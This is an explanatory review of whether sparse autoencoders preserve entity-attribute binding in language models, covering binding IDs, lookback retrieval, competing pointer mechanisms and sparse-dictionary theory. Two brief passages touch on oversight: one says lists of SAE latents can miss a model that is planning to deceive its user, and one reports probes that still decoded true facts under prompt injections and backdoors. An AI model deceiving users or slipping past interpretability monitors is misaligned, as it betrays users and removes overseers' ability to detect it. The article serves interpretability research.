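# Whether Binding Information Survives Sparse Autoencoder Reconstruction

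## What binding is, what a sparse autoencoder does, and three ways information can survive

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and to do this well it has to keep track of who has what. Binding is the information about which attribute belongs to which entity, beyond which entities and attributes are present. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the language model's internal states to approximate each state as the sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that a person can recognize what each entry stands for. Because the reconstruction is approximate, it may not preserve binding.

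Take the text "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." A list of what it mentions reads: Alice, Paris, Bob, London. The swapped facts, "Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris.", give exactly the same list, so someone who had only the list could do no better than toss a coin when asked where Bob lives. Vectors run into the same trouble. If a model gave each word a direction and added the directions up, the sum

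$$v_{\text{Alice}} + v_{\text{Paris}} + v_{\text{Bob}} + v_{\text{London}}$$

would come out the same for both texts. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, make the point with a duck and a capybara: add their two vectors and nothing in the result tells you which animal is perched on the other.

A slight difference in scale can be enough to distinguish two orders of the same items. *Order by Scale* presents evidence from a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that order can be encoded in the relative sizes of the summed vectors, since 2a + b differs from a + 2b. A list of features therefore loses the binding if it leaves out their amounts, which may preserve it.

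Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, say that binding arises whenever a model has to reason about two or more objects of the same kind. They distinguish it from factual recall, because a model's weights can store the capital of France but not where someone named Alice lives if that fact appears only in the prompt. The model has to hold that pairing in its temporary state. They found that many models mark an entity and its attribute with matching abstract tags, which they call binding IDs.

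### Where the pairing sits, and how researchers look for it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which has a few thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. Each layer adds its output to a running sum for each token, called the residual stream, and later layers read from that sum.

Information moves between tokens only through attention. An attention head computes a query at the current token, and a key and a value at each token it can attend to. The dot product of the query and a token's key determines how much of that token's value the head copies. Suppose the question is where Bob lives. In the simplest arrangement, a head's query at the end of the question has to match the key at "London" better than the key at "Paris". Both are cities, so the key at "London" must also contain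 some information about Bob, which is the binding.

Research on binding often uses two methods, linear probing and activation patching. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a variable, such as "whose city is this?", from activations. If it succeeds, the information is present in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does with activation patching. In Feng and Steinhardt's version, they run the model on two contexts and replace the stored activations at one token of the first with those from the second. They hold the rest of the first context's activations fixed so that the change can't spread through them, then ask the model questions. If the answer changes, the replaced activations affected it.

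Both methods appear in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a study of a two-layer transformer that answers questions about made-up facts. According to the project's write-up, *Investigating Relational Composition*, each prompt held five to eight facts of the form entity, relation, value, and the model had to return the value for a given entity and relation. After the first layer, the comma that closes each fact holds an "address", the combination of that fact's entity and relation. A linear probe identified the correct address out of 1,000 possibilities every time. In the patching test, the researchers copied the right fact's address onto a wrong fact and corrupted the original. The model went from preferring the right value by about 24 points of raw output score to preferring the wrong one by about the same margin.

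### What a sparse autoencoder does to an activation

An SAE takes an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, turns $x$ into a list of $M$ non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. Each entry is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each active latent's direction by its value and adds up the results. The sum $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. Its single-layer dictionaries range from about 16,000 latents to a million, with a target of between 10 and 150 active latents per token.

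The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. With the count fixed in advance, they can train on the squared error alone. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use JumpReLU instead, which gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta$, passes values above it unchanged and zeroes everything below. The number of active latents can then vary from token to token, and the training loss charges for each one:

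$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0 .$$

Here $\|f(x)\|_0$ counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. Earlier SAEs penalized the size of the latents' values rather than the number of active latents, which had the side effect of shrinking all the values.

This loss suggests why binding might be at risk. Switching on one more latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. If the trace of Bob at "London" is a short vector, with squared length below $\lambda$, giving it a latent of its own can never lower the loss. This is true however much the model's answer depends on the trace, because the loss doesn't measure what the model does next.

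Two numbers summarize a trained SAE. L0 is the average count of active latents per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error relative to that of a trivial guess, the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean activation every time. For a given dictionary size and training method, a lower L0 usually means a higher FVU.

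FVU weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can be a poor guide to how much the direction matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into two parts, one with typically only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped this small part for that of another concept, the other concept reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the large remainder. The experiment tested concepts rather than bindings, but a binding signal could easily also have low variance and a large effect on the output.

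### Substitution and the loss score

Researchers can also test an SAE by substitution, which means replacing the activations at some layer with their reconstructions during a forward pass and letting the model continue. They usually measure the rise in next-token loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually came next. In a table from *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 19 raises the loss by 0.58, and one with an L0 of 626 raises it by 0.007. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual, a rise of 0.58 means that the true next token gets about 56% of its original probability, on (geometric) average.

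Many papers convert the rise in loss into "loss recovered", a percentage scale where 0% is the loss after wiping out the activation entirely. The SAE with an L0 of 19 scores 92% on this scale, which makes the damage seem much smaller. Gao and colleagues object that wiping out the residual stream is so destructive that almost anything looks good by comparison. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, recovers 98.2% of the loss by this measure. Yet GPT-4's loss with the SAE in place is what they would expect from a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

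Where the substitution happens also matters. In *Gemma Scope*, the predecessor of the Gemma 3 collection, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found similar FVU for SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of single sublayers, but substitution on the residual stream consistently raised loss more. They attribute this to the residual stream carrying everything the earlier layers pass on, whereas one sublayer's output is a small addition to it. Replacing the residual stream at every token is therefore the stricter test for binding, because if researchers replace only one sublayer's output, the pairing may bypass the SAE.

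Even then, an SAE could destroy binding completely and barely raise the average loss over ordinary text. Suppose that one token in 500 requires the model to choose between two candidates by their binding, and that an SAE destroys the binding but leaves everything else intact. On those tokens the model goes from near certainty to a coin toss, which raises the loss by about 0.69. Averaged over all tokens, the rise is 0.0014, a fifth of the rise already seen with the L0-626 SAE. (The one-in-500 rate is made up, and the true rate surely varies a lot with the text.) Detecting the damage therefore requires a test built from questions like "Where does Bob live?"

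### Three questions that discussions often merge

"Does binding survive the SAE?" can mean at least three things.

**Does the model still answer correctly when it runs on reconstructions?** Substituting reconstructions for the original activations on a suitable task answers this behavioral question. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports that the small transformer described above keeps its full accuracy on reconstructed activations.

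Correct answers are evidence about binding only if we substitute the reconstruction at a layer where the model has computed the pairing but not yet used it. If we substitute it before then, later layers can still compute the pairing from the words and their positions. If we substitute it very late, attention may already have copied "London" to the end of the question, so the SAE only has to preserve the name of a city.

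In the same small transformer, someone could at best partly read the binding from a few latents. *Investigating Relational Composition* scores each latent by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of true cases in which it fires. On the residual stream, the best latent for each value scores 0.958 on average. The best latent for each joint address of entity and relation averages only 0.195, although a linear probe reads the address perfectly from the same activations. In the example, one latent would cleanly show "London", but no single latent would show whose city it is. The model can still answer perfectly from the reconstruction, presumably because the address is spread over many latents that add up to the right vector.

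Conversely, a latent might fire exactly when the text pairs Bob with London, but the decoder might write its direction too weakly for the attention head to find the match. Someone could then read the correct pairing from the latents even though the model gets it wrong. Shi and colleagues make the more general point that a concept may be readable from a few latents without the model using it.

What can be read from the latents can depend on whether their values are used or only which ones are active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes a toy model in which the values of some latents, not just whether they are active, correspond to different orderings of the input. Recording only which latents are active would miss the order there.

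Lists of active latents have a further weakness, which Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) measured in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They compared the latents active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same noun after an adjective, as in "yellow shovel". If latents were independent labels, the adjective would add some and remove none. Sufficiently wide SAEs come close to this on synthetic data. In real language models, however, they found a substantial mismatch between how much the adjective changes the meaning for a person and how much it changes the set of active latents. This makes a list of latents an unreliable record of which object has which property, though it doesn't show that binding is lost.

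Binding matters for safety work such as checking whether a model is planning deceptively, which is one of the uses McDougall and colleagues hope for. Suppose the active latents on a passage include one for "deceive" and one for "user". The model may be planning to deceive the user, or the user may be asking for help with a character who deceives people, or reporting a scam. The list of active latents is the same in each case, so a reader who guesses how the two concepts are related can raise a false alarm or miss real deception.

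**Is binding over-represented in the reconstruction error?** Every SAE loses some information, so the useful comparison is between its loss of binding information and its average loss. The binding subspace is the set of directions in which changing the activation changes which attribute the model retrieves. The binding error ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) inside that subspace divided by the overall FVU. If the ratio is above 1, the SAE loses more of the binding information than it loses on average.

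A model can still answer correctly when the ratio is high. Suppose an SAE has an overall FVU of 0.10 and preserves the direction of the binding component but shrinks it to 30% of its original length. The FVU inside the subspace is then 0.7 squared, or 0.49, and the ratio is nearly 5. An attention head that picks the best match may still pick "London" for Bob, because the right key still scores above the wrong one, though by a smaller margin. Conversely, an SAE that loses 40% of the variance in every direction has a ratio of exactly 1 and may well cause wrong answers.

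Researchers also call the error "dark matter", which causes some confusion because the term has a second meaning. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses it for the variance an SAE fails to explain, while Wattenberg and Viégas use it for features or relations that the standard methods can't find. The address in the small transformer comes close to dark matter in Wattenberg and Viégas's sense, even though the SAE on that residual stream leaves only about 0.3% of the variance unexplained.

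## How language models store and look up bindings in context

An SAE can only damage binding information in the activations it rewrites. Researchers have located some of that information by changing activations and observing the effect on the model's answers. For short texts, much of the evidence suggests that bound words such as "Bob" and "London" share a tag. Researchers disagree about what the tag encodes and whether models rely on it alone, and both questions affect what a reconstruction has to keep.

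### Matching tags

In Feng and Steinhardt's account, the model gives a person and their city the same tag, or binding ID, which doesn't depend on who the person is or where they live. The model stores Bob's tag with his name at the token "Bob", and the same tag with his city at "London". When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose tag matches his.

They tested this mainly on LLaMA-30b, using texts such as "Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand." The question asks for a city, so the model also has to recall the country's capital.

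If the account is right, activations should be interchangeable between texts, a property Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. The activations at "France" should contain the country and the first pair's tag, and nothing else that affects the answer. Feng and Steinhardt replaced these activations with those at the first country in a text about different people. When asked about Alice, the model then favored the capital of the new country, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. This is hard to explain if the activations at "France" store Alice's name, because the replacements came from a text that never mentioned her.

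A model might instead match names to countries by their positions in the text. The LLaMA and Pythia models encode position by rotating queries and keys inside each attention layer, not by adding anything to the residual stream, so Feng and Steinhardt could change a token's apparent position without changing its activations. They gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until they had swapped, and did the same with the countries. The answers hardly changed, apart from a general preference for whichever country came later, which their accuracy scores correct for. If models relied on position alone, substituting an SAE's reconstructions for the activations would damage binding much less, because the rotations would stay the same.

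Their most direct test assumes that the model simply adds the tag to the content. The activation at attribute $a$ of pair $k$ is then

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

where $f_A(a)$ is the vector for the attribute and $b_A(k)$ is the vector for the tag. Over many texts the content averages out to the same thing at the first and second attribute, so the difference between the two averages is $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples. They added it to the activation at the first attribute and subtracted it at the second, which should swap the tags. They did the same for the names. Accuracy here means agreement with the original text:

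| Change | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the attributes' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping both restores the match, and accuracy recovers. Random vectors of the same length as the tag difference left accuracy at 0.97 or above, so an SAE error of that length could be harmless if it pointed in an unrelated direction.

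The swapped pairing also affects answers that require a further reasoning step. In a harder task, LLaMA-65b is given a text about where people live and a question that includes more facts, such as that the person living in Paris likes tan and the person living in Edinburgh likes rust. Swapping either set of tags cut accuracy on the two people's favorite colors from 0.73 and 0.79 to between 0.24 and 0.28. Swapping both sets brought it back to 0.71 and 0.77.

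The model also appears to use much the same tags whatever the text is about. With three pairs in the text, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33), and then inserted differences between tags estimated from other tasks. Differences from a task about favorite foods raised accuracy to 0.80, and those from a task about colored shapes raised it to 0.71, compared with 0.88 for differences from the original task.

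### What the tags encode

The simplest thing a tag could encode is order, with one value for the first pair mentioned, another for the second, and so on. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for order with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the". They took the activation at the box's letter in that last sentence. In layer 8 of Llama2-7B, these activations line up along the first principal component in the order the text mentioned the boxes, regardless of their letters. The pattern is less clear in early and late layers.

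Moving the activation along this direction changes the answer. In one example, where the correct answer was "coffee", one step made the model answer "stone" and two steps made it answer "map", as expected. Three steps should have given "coat", the fourth object, but gave "map" again. Four, five and six steps gave the fifth, sixth and seventh objects. Dai and colleagues explain the repeated answer by proposing that each place in the order occupies a range along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay inside a range or jump over one. On average over many texts, the number of steps that most favored an object roughly matched its place in the list.

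When Dai and colleagues put filler text of varying length at the start, the coordinate along the first component still followed the order of mention and had almost no correlation with token position. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that a token's apparent position hardly matters.

It's less clear how closely order and binding are connected. Dai and colleagues also wrote texts that mention objects and boxes without placing one in the other, such as "the bell and Box F are scattered around". The coordinates of objects and boxes were still strongly correlated, though slightly less than in the original texts. The direction therefore mostly encodes order, which works as a binding tag when the third object is in the third box. But when several objects shared a box, an object's coordinate still tended to be closest to that of its own box, which order alone doesn't obviously explain. Dai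 and colleagues took all of these activations from the question, so the results don't show how the model stores order in the preceding text.

Two other studies look for binding in the activations without assuming that order represents it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, found a subspace in which bound tokens have similar activations. When the text is "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", "Greg" is similar to "nurse" in this subspace but not to "physicist". Their probes use this similarity to assemble facts such as "Greg works as a nurse". They trained the probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. In tests with prompt injections, backdoors and gender bias, the decoded facts still matched the text even when the model's answers did not.

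*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) uses the attribute token alone to predict which entity the attribute belongs to. On the gender-bias texts, the predictions had an accuracy of 0.95 when the text agreed with a stereotype and 0.94 when it went against one, higher than the averages reported for Feng, Russell and Steinhardt's method. So at least in those texts, the model's representation of the word "female" contains easily decoded information about which person the word describes.

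### From the tag to the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the retrieval through the layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The paper is mainly about beliefs, but the model has to bind a person, a container and a drink to answer the question.

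In a recurring pattern called a lookback, the model copies the same reference to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is the information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the token where the model needs that information. An attention head forms its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses, then copies the payload from the token whose address matches the pointer.

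The model uses two lookbacks to answer. At "beer", it has stored order tags that mark Bob as the first person, the bottle as the first container, and beer as the first drink. A question about Bob and the bottle puts the same person and container tags at the final token. The first lookback uses these two tags as a pointer to retrieve the "first drink" tag, and the second uses that tag as a pointer to retrieve the word "beer".

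A patching test shows whether the activation at the final token holds the answer itself or only a pointer to it. Suppose a story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is "coffee". The researchers replaced the final token's activation with one from another story, where tea was the first drink and the correct answer. The model should then output "tea" if the copied activation holds the answer, or "beer" if it holds only a pointer to the first drink. Patching at any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases.

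An SAE test of binding in this model should therefore be run on the final token at layers 34 to 52. At those layers, the token still encodes which drink the question is about as an order tag, and the reconstruction has to preserve that information. Patching the drink tokens had its strongest effect at layers 33 to 38.

Prakash and other coauthors had already studied the attention heads involved in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). Prakash and colleagues summarize that work as showing that a small set of heads tracks an entity's positional information and uses it to retrieve the attribute.

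Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested the pointer in small transformers trained from scratch. The input has the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", with arbitrary tokens in place of the words, and the answer is "tall". Using half of the entities, they averaged the activations at the final token separately for questions about the first pair and questions about the second. For the other half, they subtracted one average from the final token's activations and added the other. The model switched to the other entity's attribute every time. Since the averages came from different entities, the pointer can't depend on the name.

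Whether a model developed such tags depended on its training data. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, the same swap worked 23% of the time. These are toy networks with two pairs per input, so they provide little evidence about which layers carry the signal in a large pretrained model or how large it is there.

### One tag or several signals

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, argue that order tags are only part of the explanation. They point out that Feng and Steinhardt, and Prakash and colleagues, used only two or three groups of entities and always asked for the last item in a group. Dai and colleagues and the 2024 study of attention heads used seven groups, but their positional accounts predicted the models' behavior less faithfully. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used up to 20 groups and tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

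They distinguish three mechanisms, which they set against each other in an experiment. The original text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the final token of the second text into the run on the first, just before the model retrieves the answer. What the model then says depends on the kind of pointer in that activation:

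- **Positional:** the pointer means "the second pair", and the answer is "jam".
- **Lexical:** the pointer means "whatever goes with Ann", and the answer is "ale".
- **Reflexive:** the pointer leads directly to the token "pie", and the answer is "pie".

If the copied activation had no effect, the model would still say "tea".

When the list had 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost fully determined gemma-2-2b-it's answers for groups at the beginning and end. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers were items near the position it indicated. The lexical mechanism was strongest when the requested item was the last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism was strongest when the requested item was the first.

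This difference arises because attention only runs backward. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can store Tim's name, but "Tim" can't store anything about tea, because "tea" comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't find the "Tim" token by looking for information about tea stored there. Instead, it stores a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and retrieves that pointer when the question mentions tea. To check that this is a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was a word absent from the original. Copying the activation at the same layer no longer made the model give the second text's answer. Copying it one layer later did, because by then the activation held the retrieved word.

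They combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers indicate. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$ that is wider when $i_P$ is in the middle of the list, and each of the other two terms favors a single group. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions for gemma-2-2b-it averaged 0.95. An exact positional pointer on its own scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by treating all groups as equally likely.

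That comparison somewhat exaggerates the failure of the positional account. Much of the gap comes from treating position as exact, since a positional bell curve with no lexical or reflexive term scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. The experiment also mostly makes the mechanisms disagree, whereas in ordinary text they all point to the same answer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional pointer agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer both indicated.

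As lists grew from 3 to 20 groups, the positional signal's influence on the middle of the list declined steadily, and linear probes had more trouble identifying the middle groups' positions from the activations. Padding the shorter lists to the length of the longest hardly changed this pattern, so the number of groups matters more than the number of words. However, about 10,000 tokens of filler weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one more blurred.

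The two accounts mostly apply to different texts. In texts with two pairs, factorizability is strong evidence for abstract tags, and the tests with 20 groups don't undermine it. But even short texts have exceptions, including one that Feng and Steinhardt found. They gave an instruction-tuned model, tulu-13b, a list of options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then copied in activations from a list with the letters swapped. Copying only the activations at the end of each option word and the space after it was nearly enough to make the model use the other labeling. Those tokens and their positions were the same in both lists, so the activations there must have contained the letter itself. This resembles the lexical mechanism, as does the entity-relation address in the small transformer that answers questions about made-up facts.

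An SAE test with two people and two cities would therefore mostly measure how well the order tag survives. An SAE could pass that test and still fail on a list of 20, where the model also needs the name stored at the attribute.

### What a reconstruction has to keep

The studies differ in how precisely they locate the signal:

| Study | Tokens | Layers | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Steinhardt, mostly LLaMA-30b | names (and the token after each), attributes | not separated, since they changed all layers together | one direction with two pairs |
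| Dai and colleagues, Llama2-7B | entity in the question | middle layers, such as 8 | mainly one, in a plane of two |
| Prakash and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | attributes; final token | 33–38; 34–52 | "low-rank", with no number in the main text |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues, gemma-2-2b-it | items in the list; final token | 12–19 (reflexive 6–12); 16–18 | not reported |
| Li and Webb, small transformers | query token | tag-reading heads in the first layer | one direction with two pairs |

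Feng and Steinhardt's and Li and Webb's experiments each yield a single direction because they subtract one average from another, and the result is always one vector. With $n$ tags, the differences span at most $n-1$ dimensions. *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, a blog post by jackransome, gives a rank of up to 20 for the subspaces that Prakash and colleagues swapped. The lexical signal probably needs more dimensions than an order tag because it has to distinguish any name that might occur.

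None of the five papers' main texts compares the length of the tag with that of the rest of the activation, the number that would help most in predicting whether an SAE devotes a latent to the tag. Dai and colleagues come closest, since order is the direction of greatest variation in their layer-8 activations. But all of those activations come from a box's letter in the same sentence frame, where little else varies. Order must account for a far smaller share of the variation in activations from the ordinary text on which researchers train SAEs.

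**Recurring or continuous values.** With two pairs, the model uses two tags that recur across names and topics, but the space around them is continuous. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with combinations of three measured ones. The model still answered well if the two new tags were far enough apart, but its accuracy fell to about 50% if they were close together. An SAE that distorts the tags but keeps them apart may therefore do no harm when there are two people. With 20 people, neighboring tags already overlap, so the same distortion could easily shift the answer to a neighbor. The lexical signal has as many values as there are entities, so a dictionary with one latent per value would need a great many latents. Some researchers suspect that sparse dictionaries may also fail to capture ID vectors, for different reasons.

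Prakash and colleagues have the best evidence that attention matches tags through queries and keys. In their experiments, the patching effects move from the pointer to the answer within a few layers, and the query weights of heads in the later layers align with the subspace that holds the pointer. Feng and Steinhardt suggest this mechanism as a possibility, and Dai and colleagues leave the mechanism open. A network can also use such a tag without attention, since Li and Webb's swap worked just as well in a network that had none.

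Gur-Arieh and colleagues traced the two sides of the match in gemma-2-2b-it by blocking attention between particular tokens. When they stopped the final token from attending to the entity in the question and the token after it, accuracy fell from 98% to 8%. But when they stopped that entity from attending to any of the items in the list, accuracy in the lexical case was still 90%. The lexical pointer can therefore come from the name in the question, which is ordinary content that a decent SAE should preserve. An SAE is more likely to disrupt this mechanism at the attribute in the list, where the reconstruction has to keep a trace of a different word.

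The errors at different attributes also have to be considered together. Ignoring position and normalization, a head with query $q$ and key matrix $W_K$ prefers "London" to "Paris" by

$$q^\top W_K\,(x_{\text{London}} - x_{\text{Paris}}).$$

If the SAE leaves errors $e_{\text{London}}$ and $e_{\text{Paris}}$, substitution reduces this preference by $q^\top W_K\,(e_{\text{London}} - e_{\text{Paris}})$. Errors that are the same at both cities cancel, even though they raise the fraction of variance unexplained. If the SAE replaces both tags with their average, the errors are opposite and the head can no longer use the tags to distinguish the cities, although each city may still look well reconstructed.

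## What theory predicts a sparse dictionary will do with bindings

Whether training pushes an SAE to average tags away depends on how the model combines content with binding. Wattenberg and Viégas consider several mechanisms and work out what a sparse dictionary should do with each. They call their arguments conjectural and assume idealized settings in which feature vectors are random, features occur independently, and the dictionary finds whatever sparse structure exists. Later mathematical results relax some of these assumptions, but most of those results aren't about binding and must be adapted to apply to it.

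### A copy of each feature for every slot

Suppose a model has to store in one vector that a duck is sitting on a capybara. It can keep the order by multiplying the two feature vectors by different fixed matrices before adding them:

$$r = Ax + By.$$

Here $x$ is the animal on top and $y$ is the one underneath. A duck on top contributes $Av_{\text{duck}}$, and a duck underneath contributes $Bv_{\text{duck}}$. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations of a high-dimensional space, these two vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the vectors for every other animal. A later layer can detect a duck on top by taking the dot product of $r$ with $Av_{\text{duck}}$. The result is slightly noisier than it would be if $r$ didn't encode the order, because the same space now holds twice as many directions.

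With $m$ features, such vectors are sparse sums of $2m$ directions, so an SAE trained on them should learn $2m$ latents. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates "echo" features. Binding survives in this case, both in the reconstruction and in the latents, because one latent fires for a duck on top and another for a duck underneath. However, the dictionary is longer, and nothing in it shows that the two latents represent the same duck. Lists of three items would produce three copies of each feature.

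Echo features could also mislead someone who wants to change a model's behavior. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one, so toxicity has one direction for the current token and another for the previous token. A probe trained on the last token of a prompt might find only the previous-token direction. Subtracting that direction could do little if the model's next token depends mostly on the current-token direction.

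Attention heads do something similar, since each head multiplies what it copies by a fixed matrix. But the matrices have low rank, the network has nonlinearities, and different heads don't necessarily write in nearly perpendicular directions. If the copies point in similar directions, an SAE may not separate them.

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of model, one that represents images and text in a shared space. A concept in these models can have one direction for images and another for text. For baseball, the two were about 55 degrees apart. The paper proves that with $n$ concepts and at least $2n$ latents, giving each direction its own latent minimizes the reconstruction loss to leading order. The proof assumes that features are very rare and that the SAE activates one latent at a time. With fewer latents, some directions have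 to share a latent. Applied to binding, sharing would mean that "duck on top" and "duck underneath" both become "duck", and the reconstruction would lose the order.

How strongly the loss discourages two copies from sharing a latent depends on the angle between them. If the copies are perpendicular, equally long and equally common, a single latent can capture at most half of their combined squared length, so the loss penalizes sharing heavily. Now suppose the activation at "London" has a content part with squared length 9 and a tag with squared length 1, and the tag points one way for the first pair in a text and the opposite way for the second. A single latent along the content captures nine tenths of the squared length in both cases, but it misses the tag, which carries the entire binding. The theory therefore predicts echo features for bindings that change an activation a lot, and possibly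 no trace of bindings that change it a little.

Copies also make activations less sparse, because a vector that stores several items has several slots filled at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an SAE recovers the true features if they are extremely rare, and shows that it can fail otherwise. In one example, two features with true values of 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions. They partly cancel in the activation, and the SAE gives them values of 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is still perfect, so substituting it into the model would change nothing, but someone reading the latents would miss one of the features.

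### Tags that need only differ from one another

The matching tags that Feng and Steinhardt found raise a different problem. Wattenberg and Viégas write the match as

$$A_{\text{id}}\,t_i \approx A_{\text{id}}\,t_j,$$

where $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the activations at two tokens and $A_{\text{id}}$ is a low-rank matrix that extracts the tag. Bob's tag has to match London's and differ from Alice's, but it doesn't have to resemble the tag that Bob, or any second person in a list, had in the previous text. If the tags were effectively random from one text to the next, they would form no clusters, and there would be no recurring direction for a latent to represent.

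An SAE could still reconstruct the tags by covering the whole subspace that contains them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that an optimal dictionary needs two latents, one for each sign, to represent a quantity that varies along a single direction and is active more than half the time. If the tags filled 20 dimensions, about 40 latents could cover them. But a random tag would activate around 20 of those at once, each carrying only a small part of the signal. In an SAE that allows 64 active latents per token, those 20 would take up nearly a third of the limit.

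Sparse training discourages such an arrangement. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyzes the favorable case in which the dictionary's directions span the relevant subspace exactly, so without a sparsity penalty the SAE could reconstruct the signal perfectly. With the penalty, the SAE preserves signals that are concentrated in one direction and suppresses those spread over many small coordinates. Random tags would therefore fall mostly into the reconstruction error.

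The best reply is that models seem to reuse their tags. Feng and Steinhardt's tag differences transferred between texts about different people and even between topics. If the same "second pair" tag appears whenever a text lists things, it's a common direction, and an SAE can learn a latent for it just as it learns one for cities. Under Feng and Steinhardt's additive formula, content plus tag, the dictionary needs only one latent per item and one per tag. This reply doesn't apply to the lexical signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, because that signal differs from name to name.

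### Every combination as a separate feature

A model could also bind two vectors by multiplying them. The outer product $xy^\top$ is a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$th number of $x$ times the $j$th number of $y$. It distinguishes the order, because $xy^\top$ generally differs from $yx^\top$, and multiplying it by $y$ gives back a multiple of $x$. But a table with $n^2$ entries doesn't fit in an activation with $n$ numbers, so the model would have to compress it with some projection $\pi$. If $x$ is a sparse sum of features $v_i$ with amounts $a_i$, and $y$ is another with amounts $b_j$, the result is

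$$r = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,\pi(v_i v_j^\top).$$

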